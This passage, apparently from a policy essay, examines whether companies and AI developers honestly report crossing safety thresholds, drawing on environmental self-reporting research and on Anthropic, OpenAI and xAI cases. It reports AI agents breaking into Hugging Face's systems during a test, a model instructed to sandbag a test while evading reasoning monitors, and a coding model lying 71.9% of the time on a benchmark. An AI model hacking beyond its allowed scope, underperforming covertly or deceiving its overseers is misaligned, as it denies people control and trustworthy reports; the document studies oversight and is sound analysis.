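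For every company known to have failed to meet its target, between three and four stopped reporting on theirs. A company can do this for innocent reasons, such as a merger or a switch to a more ambitious goal. The failure rate would be about 8% if all the unreported targets had been met and 39% if none had, and outsiders can't tell where in that range it falls.

Announcing a target had earned these companies better press coverage and higher environmental scores. Missing one led to no significant change in either, or in the company's share price. Under Premise 4, companies report more readily when reporting does them little harm, and admitting failure seems to have done these companies very little. Many companies still didn't report an outcome, perhaps because nobody was asking. The companies that admitted failure may also have been the ones that expected a mild reaction, and others might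 have suffered more.

A regulator could require companies to publish a final report on every target they announce, including those they abandon. The American state laws on AI partly do this by requiring developers that materially change their frameworks to publish their reasons.

### Lower fines for companies that confess

Chemical companies and those who made climate pledges were reporting on goals they had chosen. When a government sets the rule, a company that breaks it has to decide whether to report the violation. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the authorities should penalize offenders less for violations they report themselves.

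Suppose 200 of a region's 1,000 plants have secretly dumped chemicals. The regulator investigates 10% of plants at random and fines each offender it finds $100,000, so dumping costs an offender $10,000 on average. The regulator then offers a reduced fine of $9,900 to any plant that confesses. A plant that looks only at its average loss will confess, and dumping still costs nearly as much as before.

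Without the offer, the regulator would investigate 100 plants and find about 20 offenders. With it, all 200 offenders report themselves, and the regulator needs to investigate only 80 of the remaining 800 plants to keep the threat credible. It collects about $2 million in fines either way. Kaplow and Shavell also count the lower risk to offenders as a gain, because offenders make a fixed payment instead of risking a larger fine.

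The discount can't replace the threat of an investigation. If the regulator investigated only 1% of plants, keeping quiet would cost an offender $1,000 on average, and no plant would pay $9,900 to confess.

The EPA has offered a discount of this kind since 1995. Its Audit Policy reduces or waives civil penalties for violations that a company discovers through a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*). A full waiver is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports, because a plant that expected one could break the rules, report itself, and pay only to correct the violation.

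A company also has to look for a violation before it can confess to one. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) points out that looking is risky, because finding a problem may make a regulator more likely to learn of it, for instance from a disgruntled employee. An AI developer that fears what tests would show could likewise run fewer of them and truthfully say that it knows of no crossed threshold. A regulator that reduces penalties for developers that confess should therefore also require the tests.

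### Who confesses, and to what

Two studies of the Audit Policy differ on whether inspections lead companies to disclose violations. In *Turning Themselves In*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compares 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others, and reports no evidence that inspections and enforcement affected disclosure.

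The choice of comparison group may explain this. The 551 other companies had all been caught breaking environmental law in the same period, so presumably many of them had been inspected too. Comparing them with companies that reported their own violations will tend to miss the effect of inspections. Evidence from Mexico also favors Short and Toffel, since *Environmental Deterrence in Developing Countries* reports that inspections and fines made plants more likely to report toxic releases.

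Both American studies found that larger companies were more likely to disclose. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reports that companies tended to use the policy for breaches of reporting rules, and less for the more serious violations of emission limits or permits. A regulator could therefore receive many disclosures and still learn little about the worst violations. If AI developers behave the same way, they will report a late filing more readily than the release of a model after a badly run test.

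Whether disclosing violations predicts better behavior seems to depend on the company's record. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities that had disclosed violations and promised to police themselves. On average, these facilities later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But both results came from facilities that already had clean records, and Toffel and Short found no such evidence for those with a history of problems.

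In the version they published in 2011, Toffel and Short also found that self-reporting companies improved their compliance and environmental performance. They concluded that regulators had been right to shift inspections elsewhere.

Selection effects complicate this conclusion. A recent inspection makes a facility more likely to report its own violations, but it could also lead the facility to clean up without any promise to police itself. Managers who report violations may already be more conscientious in ways that no database records. Fewer inspections also uncover fewer violations, so a facility that regulators have stopped visiting can appear to comply better than it does. The fall in toxic releases is less vulnerable to this last problem than a fall in recorded violations would be.

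Selection can still help a regulator decide where to send inspectors, because it is enough to know that better companies confess, even if confessing didn't improve them. Toffel and Short use the economic idea of a signal to explain why better companies might confess. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if bad ones find it too difficult or risky to copy. Joining Responsible Care was easy, and it attracted companies with worse pollution. Disclosing a violation is riskier, because it invites attention to the rest of the company's operations.

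This complicates the discount that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. A larger discount should bring in more reports, but each report is then weaker evidence that the company that made it is trustworthy. A regulator should therefore offer a larger discount if it wants to learn about violations, and a smaller one if it wants to identify trustworthy companies. An AI regulator might care more about learning of violations, since it oversees only a few large developers and can watch them all.

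Short has also studied what makes companies keep their promises to police themselves. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that such companies complied better only under certain conditions, and that watching them worked better than warning them. This fits the inequality given earlier.

### When the law requires a plan

Companies can confess to breaking a rule only if one exists, and regulators sometimes know too little to write one. They can instead require each company to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this approach from two more familiar ones. A technology-based rule tells a company what equipment to install, and a performance-based rule tells it what result to achieve. Under management-based regulation, the law requires the company to plan but lets it choose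 both the equipment and the result.

A food processor might have to identify the steps where bacteria could get into its products, choose a safe cooking temperature, and keep records showing that it cooked at that temperature. California's SB 53 and the laws modeled on it work similarly.

Coglianese and Lazer studied cases in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They argue that the approach can work when the regulated companies differ a lot and the regulator has trouble measuring the results it wants. The regulator could prescribe one technology if the companies were alike, or set a limit if it could measure results easily.

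AI clearly meets the second condition, because nobody can measure a reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. It meets the first less well, because a handful of companies train broadly similar models, and a common rule would suit them better than it would suit thousands of food plants. Ball's point about the pace of change is the stronger reason for flexibility in AI.

The second condition also creates a problem for honest reporting, because a regulator that can't measure results can't easily tell a good plan from one that a company wrote only to satisfy the law. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this kind of regulation entangles governments and companies far more than other kinds do. Officials have to intervene at several stages of a company's work, and it is often unclear what counts as good management. A government that adopts this approach because it lacks expertise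 may still need a good deal of expertise to supervise the plans.

In the 1990s, fourteen American states tried the approach on toxic chemicals by requiring manufacturers to review their processes and set goals for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* uses data on just over 31,000 plants and finds that those under such laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did. The laws were mandatory, so selection bias is less of a problem here than in the evidence on voluntary programs. But the plants again reported their own releases, and a drop in pollution doesn't establish that their plans were candid.

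In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash think that management-based strategies deserve more attention, but that their benefits are unlikely to be large or dependable enough for them to become the main form of environmental protection.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The best evidence on honest reporting comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how auditors worked and then checked the auditors' reports against fresh measurements. The government set the pollution limits, which stayed the same throughout.

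Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify any who filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, and some auditors probably never took the pollution readings.

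Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
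2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover a real audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

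Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare honesty under the two systems.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
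| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The false figures clustered just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

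Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system than at the others. This suggests that the change didn't come from using better auditors, and that auditors' dishonesty was mostly a response to who hired, paid and checked them.

Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

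This pattern makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. Truthful reports changed behavior where a plant expected the regulator to act on them. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than 50% received a closure warning or lost their electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the usual system, apparently because they thought someone might check there too. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and carried on as before.

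About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, although they risked closure under the law, and the reform didn't significantly change that. Particularly dirty plants may have preferred to submit nothing. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and her co-authors warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

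Gujarat's experience weakens the case for imposed thresholds in one respect. According to Premise 7, a company can't rewrite an imposed threshold when it becomes expensive. These plants couldn't rewrite theirs, but they paid for false readings instead. Reports became much more truthful under the same limits once plants no longer controlled their auditors. Nobody tested a self-set limit in the same way, so the experiment can't show which kind would have worked better, but it does show that reporting can improve greatly without changing who sets the threshold.

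Audits of AI developers could have the same weakness as Gujarat's usual system. Illinois bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund that all developers pay into, and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests.

In one way, those repeat tests would be more reliable than the ones in Gujarat. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can get different readings, whereas a stored copy of an AI model stays the same. But a model's score depends on the testers' tools and effort much more than a smoke reading does. The regulator would have to specify the tools and effort in advance, or a developer could blame any discrepancy on the second team's methods.

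## Whether developers say that they have crossed their own thresholds

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could return to a chimney and take a second reading. Nobody routinely rechecks AI developers' results this way, so outsiders judge their honesty mainly from the developers' own publications and a few independent reviews. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each had models at or near their own thresholds, and have responded in quite different ways.

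### Anthropic's precautionary declaration

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needed Level 3 safeguards once it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic applied those safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) explains that Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

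The declaration matched what the company seems to have believed, and it required a lot of work. Anthropic had to make its models much harder to jailbreak, which means tricking a model into giving help it is trained to refuse. It also had to limit how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy a model. Many departments had to take part, and their staff had other priorities. Karnofsky isn't sure these measures deserved so much effort, but he believes Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy.

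This case fits fairly well with Premise 4, that a self-set threshold threatens a developer less. Anthropic had chosen a demanding response that turned out to be achievable, and it could release the model once the safeguards were in place.

### Pressure at the higher thresholds

People at Anthropic understood the policy to require protection against government-backed hackers once a model reached the next thresholds. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

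Karnofsky also thought a pause would achieve little. Anthropic would probably be unable to prove that its model was dangerous, so other companies and governments might treat the pause as a false alarm. A declaration would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to anyone else. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant abilities, and similar pressure to declare that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls."

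These two statements deserve different weight. Few companies let a senior employee admit in public that the company's risk assessments were under this kind of pressure. Karnofsky had a reason to emphasize the pressure, because he had been pushing to change the policy for about a year and it was one of his main arguments. But GovAI reports that Anthropic cited the same incentive to justify the change, and the inequality for declaring or concealing would also predict it.

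His belief that nobody made an unreasonable judgment is weaker evidence. If pressure had led staff to favor convenient interpretations of ambiguous test results, they would probably have found those interpretations reasonable too. To tell whether the pressure changed a result, outsiders would need to see the internal assessments, including any that management sent back for more work.

GovAI recounts that the first version of the old policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The consequences of crossing a threshold may therefore have been milder than a pause. However, GovAI thinks that using this clause would have given Anthropic a new reason to slant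 its reports, because it would have wanted to argue that its own model added little to the existing risk.

### What Anthropic rewrote

Version 3 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment and changed what counts as a crossing. The old policy had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic then had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A model reached the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress, which Anthropic interpreted as achieving in one year what would take two at the 2018–2024 rate.

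Version 3.0 kept only the second test, so a model that could do everything a junior researcher does without being able to double the pace of progress would have crossed a threshold in January 2026 but not in March. Anthropic now merely recommends that the whole industry provide a strong safety argument at the remaining threshold, although GovAI expects Anthropic's risk reports to contain some of the same analysis.

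Premise 7 predicts this behavior from a developer free to revise its own threshold. Anthropic's leaders thought the higher threshold might be only two years away, so the lower one was presumably closer. That doesn't establish that they moved it to avoid a declaration. "Entry-level researcher" is a vague standard, and a model might do that job without making the world much more dangerous. But whatever their reason, the regulator loses an early warning.

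The new policy also removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyberattacks, without explanation. Cyberattacks had never been a full category in the old policy, only something Anthropic was assessing. But six months later came the most important declaration in the industry so far, which concerned a cyber threshold, and Anthropic's version 3.0 had no such threshold. It did add a category for "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model manipulates how its successors are trained or used.

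In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report estimates the overall risk from its models and explains why the company continues to develop and release them. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it decides that they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier in these reports, because Anthropic no longer faces excessive self-imposed consequences for reaching certain conclusions. A report is supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, rather than prove that the company has met a standard.

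He also has some evidence that publication restrains people. Since Anthropic published a report on its Level 3 safeguards, he has seen colleagues object to weakening a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next update. This may be a milder version of the pressure he complained about, but it pushes staff to keep the safeguard rather than deny the risk.

Some consequences remain. Anthropic has promised to keep its Level 3 safeguards whatever its competitors do. If it justifies a release partly by arguing that the model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. But Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the report has significant redactions and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar. In other cases, GovAI writes, the company is "grading its own homework".

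### METR's review

In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had said that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

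Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but the main reason for it will disappear as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This isn't evidence that Anthropic misstated its beliefs.

The redactions are more troubling. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what its monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them, but the redactions still gave the public a better impression of the monitoring than METR had. METR developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, so it is not a complete outsider, but that history doesn't seem to have softened its review.

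Anthropic's recent decisions on biology are harder to fault, partly because they required little of the company. Its new policy separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons, which called for safeguards it had already promised to maintain. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he doubted that tests of this kind would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Readers can now focus mainly on whether the tests are good, whereas under the old policy they would have had to ask whether Anthropic was avoiding a pause.

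### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

OpenAI has kept the link between thresholds and consequences. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. Like Anthropic's declaration, this was a precaution, as OpenAI had not established that the model met the definition.

The dispute was over which safeguards a High model required. The Midas Project, Gallagher's group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against such a model misbehaving on its own, for example by deceiving its operators. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without putting all of them in place, and The Midas Project alleged that this broke the framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber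 ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour can do less damage by itself. But OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment to conclude that the model lacked autonomy. It also interpreted the ambiguous text in its own favor when a release was at stake, although it could have amended the text beforehand.

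This defense was easier to make because the company had written the rule itself. Outsiders have little basis for contradicting a company's account of what it meant by its own rule. With an imposed threshold, the developer would have to persuade an agency or a court of its interpretation. Premise 7 is about a developer rewriting a threshold, but a developer that can reinterpret the text may not need to rewrite it.

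OpenAI explained its interpretation in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Critics could object only because OpenAI had disclosed what it was doing. By the definition used here, the report was honest about both the model's level and the missing safeguards. The dispute is over whether OpenAI kept its promise.

### From Hugging Face to Astra

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion. About a week later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with weaker restrictions on hacking than the public versions. The case shows how far incident reports can depend on the victim, although OpenAI might well have disclosed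 the break-in if Hugging Face had not done so first.

The incident also raises the question of whether OpenAI was right to rate GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. A model meets one of OpenAI's two tests for Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Whether the break-in qualifies depends on how well defended Hugging Face was, how original the attack was and how much each model contributed. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That is relevant to whether Sol was safe to release, but a capability threshold is supposed to measure what a model can do without safeguards.

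OpenAI made a much clearer declaration about Astra, a different model. On August 6, after a few days of test results, it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. On September 1, it declared that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities.

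OpenAI declared Astra Critical, although some of the test evidence could have given it a reason not to. Either of two abilities makes a model Critical, and the one OpenAI cited for Astra requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's own experts had tested Astra at length against a small number of targets, including a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest.

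Astra broke both without expert guidance. It took 29 hours to compromise a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. OpenAI's experts then directed it to the official release, which it compromised after another 12 hours. The operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI could have argued that two products aren't "many", or asked for another month of tests. It chose the less convenient reading, unlike in February.

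### Why declaring may have been affordable

The consequences of declaring a threshold crossed probably help explain the difference. OpenAI's rule about halting development of Critical models sounds like what Anthropic feared. In practice, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first announcement.

Much of the delay had also begun before anyone raised the Critical level. OpenAI says it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, after which it was already isolating its test systems and expanding its monitoring. It restarted the large run on August 28. A company that is already putting most of the safeguards in place loses less by declaring that it needs them. After the break-in, concealment would also have looked much worse if discovered.

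OpenAI may even have benefited. Calling a model the first of its kind to reach a Critical level advertises its ability to customers, and security firms might pay for that ability. Nobody outside the company can say how much this mattered, but it means that declaring great capability isn't always against a developer's interest, particularly if the developer can release the model soon afterward.

The judgment that needed the most trust in September was therefore whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It published a summary of its reasoning but kept the full safeguards report internal, partly because some details could help attackers. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. At Anthropic, Karnofsky had felt pressure on judgments about both capabilities and safeguards. Even a company that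 can be candid about a model's abilities without much harm to itself may be tempted to exaggerate its safeguards.

Some of the published test results were unflattering. Astra was better than Sol at hiding its intentions from monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI told both models to score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal that they were doing so. The monitor caught nearly every case with Sol and fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to do this covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the result isn't evidence that it cheated on its real tests. But a developer could now sincerely declare that a model is below a threshold and be wrong because the model misled it.

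### When OpenAI says a model is below the line

Declarations that a model has *not* crossed a threshold test a company's honesty better than declarations that it has, because they save the company money. The Astra system card contains two such declarations, one about self-improvement and one about the Critical level in biology.

To assess self-improvement, OpenAI asked Astra to debug 41 of its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI said this was below its indicative threshold for High, the score it uses as a rough sign that a model may have crossed. In November, it classified a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in the same category, the first model it had released at that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI credit for admitting this "rather than dodging".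 OpenAI's willingness to report this crossing makes its earlier statement that Astra was below the threshold look more credible.

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, as a precaution, after the model passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests. One of the three passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63.33% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the experts' 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions because of its safety training. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. A developer that wanted to stay under the threshold could have truthfully reported the lower score.

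OpenAI also changed its tests for Critical in biology, keeping one and replacing two others with three new ones. This could have been a quiet way of loosening the threshold. Astra fell short on all four tests, although it came fairly close on one, scoring 0.528 against an indicative threshold of 0.600. OpenAI admits that such thresholds are hard to set and calls them preliminary. It drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for the new tests.

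OpenAI also published Astra's results on the two retired tests. Astra scored 0% on one, where the threshold was 30%, and about 11% on the other, where it was 90%. The model was below the thresholds on both the old and new tests, so the change didn't decide the outcome. OpenAI also explained that some early versions of the model could infer part of the answer to one retired test from a label left in the test files. Reporting old and new measures side by side takes a developer very little effort and lets readers see whether a revision mattered.

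### A rewrite still to come

OpenAI may soon revise its thresholds. On August 18, it announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* noted the odd timing, since OpenAI had reportedly dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

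OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December. Its November reports on new models still used the High and Critical levels. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes how to contain models during research, test and monitor them before wider internal use, and protect against misuse after release.

For honest reporting, it matters whether a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold before or after changing that threshold. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework two weeks before it declared Astra Critical, but it still judged the model by the existing wording, so the public learned where Astra stood against the old threshold. Anthropic removed its lower research threshold before declaring that any model had reached it. If OpenAI's new framework raises the threshold for Critical, readers can compare the new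 threshold with a model that OpenAI has already placed above the old one.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI used a number. Its framework of August 2025, the version that left out the capability thresholds in its draft, says that a model should lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The benchmark first asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for instance by telling it to play a company spokesman, and counts how often the model contradicts its own belief.

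Later that month, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI did not apply its limit to the model because it was intended for programming, not as a general assistant. xAI made this exemption openly, since the figure appears in its own model card. The reasoning is not absurd, as few programmers ask a coding tool to act as a spokesman. But they do need it to tell the truth about whether their code works, and a limit constrains a developer much less if the developer can decide which models it covers after seeing their scores.

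In November 2025, xAI reported a rate of 49% for Grok 4.1, one point below the limit. That looks suspicious, particularly after the exemption, but one score can't show that xAI gamed the test. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions. A score of 49% then has a standard error of

√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

so the model's true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 52%. A model with a true rate of 51% would score 49% or lower about one time in ten by luck alone. An honest developer with many models would also have some that landed just under the line.

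Gaming would show up as a pattern across many scores, like the cluster of auditors' readings just under the limit in Gujarat. xAI has published far too few scores to show one. Knowing how many times it ran the test would help more. If it tested a model with a true rate of 51% five times and published the lowest score, there would be about a 42% chance that the published score was 49% or less. Training a model on similar questions could also lower its score without making it more truthful elsewhere.

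The limit is lax, since it allows a model to lie in nearly half of these cases. xAI could still report honestly that it meets the limit.

### Four kinds of outcome

These cases fall into four groups.

| Outcome | Case | What the developer disclosed | What it avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary declaration | Anthropic, May 2025; OpenAI, August 2026 | That it couldn't rule out a crossing | Little, since it adopted stricter safeguards |
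| Reinterpretation | OpenAI, February 2026 | The model's level and its own reading of the rule | Some safeguards against the model misbehaving |
| Exemption | xAI, August 2025 | A score well over the limit | Having to lower the score before release |
| Rewriting | Anthropic, February 2026 | The new policy and most of its reasons | A possible pause, and a safety case at the lower research threshold |

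None of the developers is known to have lied about a model's level. Those in the last three groups publicly reduced what a threshold would require of them, which suggests that they find it easier to change a rule than to misstate a result. A regulator reading their documents would have learned a good deal about the models but less about what the companies would do next time.

The sample is badly skewed, however, because these cases are known mainly from evidence that the developers themselves published. A developer that successfully hid a crossing would not appear in the table, so these cases can't show how often concealment happens.

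These cases fit the idea that whether a company declares a crossing depends more on what the declaration would require of it than on who set the threshold. All the thresholds were self-set. Anthropic and OpenAI declared crossings when they could meet the requirements within weeks or months, and Anthropic's staff felt pressure not to declare one when the requirement might have stopped the company for years. With so few cases, other explanations are possible, including differences between the people in charge.

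### Whether detached reports are more candid

Anthropic's rewrite provides a rough test of Karnofsky's view. If he is right, the company's reports should have become more candid after February 2026, when a bad conclusion stopped triggering a pause.

The results so far can't confirm this. Anthropic has told the public that the risk is low, but a company would say that whether or not it was being candid. Suppose an honest company in Anthropic's position would report low risk 90% of the time, and a dishonest one always would. A reader who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the company was honest would lower that only to 47% after reading a low-risk report. A report of high risk would be far more informative, since a dishonest company would never write one.

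The effect of Anthropic's policy change is also hard to isolate, because there is no comparison group and much else changed in the same year. The models became more capable, SB 53 made some false statements about catastrophic risk illegal, and METR began examining unredacted material. Any of these could make reports more candid, or at least more careful.

OpenAI is the closest available comparison, and its record doesn't support Karnofsky's theory. It kept consequences attached to its thresholds and still declared High in cybersecurity, Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement within ten months, so a developer can evidently be candid without detaching them. But OpenAI could meet its requirements quickly, and Karnofsky's complaint was about requirements that a company can't meet. His theory would face a harder test if OpenAI had a model near a threshold and didn't know how to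 build the required safeguards.

Anthropic could run a better test by applying its old entry-level researcher threshold to its present models and publishing the result, as OpenAI did with its retired biology tests. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would no longer commit the company to anything. If it announced that a model from before the rewrite had crossed, and its records showed that staff thought so at the time, then the old consequences probably suppressed reports. If staff sincerely believed that no model was close, Karnofsky would have been right that they made no unreasonable calls, and the company would have given up the pause without gaining much honesty.

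## What government-set thresholds have revealed and missed

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI wrote every threshold in those cases, and each company rewrote, reinterpreted or made an exception to one of them. According to Premise 7, developers can't do this when a government writes the threshold. Governments have imposed only a few thresholds on AI so far, and those have led developers to disclose little of what they know.

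### Counting calculations

The simplest imposed threshold is based on the amount of compute used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and required companies training models above it to tell the federal government about their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses a systemic risk.

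The main advantage of a compute threshold is that outsiders can check it. A developer using 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, will reach 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in about 29 days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 290. An inspector could compare the developer's figure with its chip purchases, electricity bills and training logs. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has standardized how to measure compute. This matters only for models close to the threshold.

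The figure is also a very weak indicator of danger. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in the information they can provide about viruses or software flaws, and in how well their safeguards work. A regulator can learn where to look from a truthful report that a model has passed 10<sup>26</sup>, but could have learned most of that from the size of the data center.

A developer can also deliberately keep training compute just below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which is above the EU's threshold. Stopping at 16 trillion tokens lowers the total to 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below it.

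Nobody seems to have documented AI models clustering just under either threshold, as the auditors' readings did in Gujarat. But the available data could hardly reveal such clustering, because many developers don't publish their training compute, outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, and few companies train models this large. The leading developers also have little reason to stay below 10<sup>25</sup>, because they would have to give up their best models. Any clustering is more likely among smaller companies.

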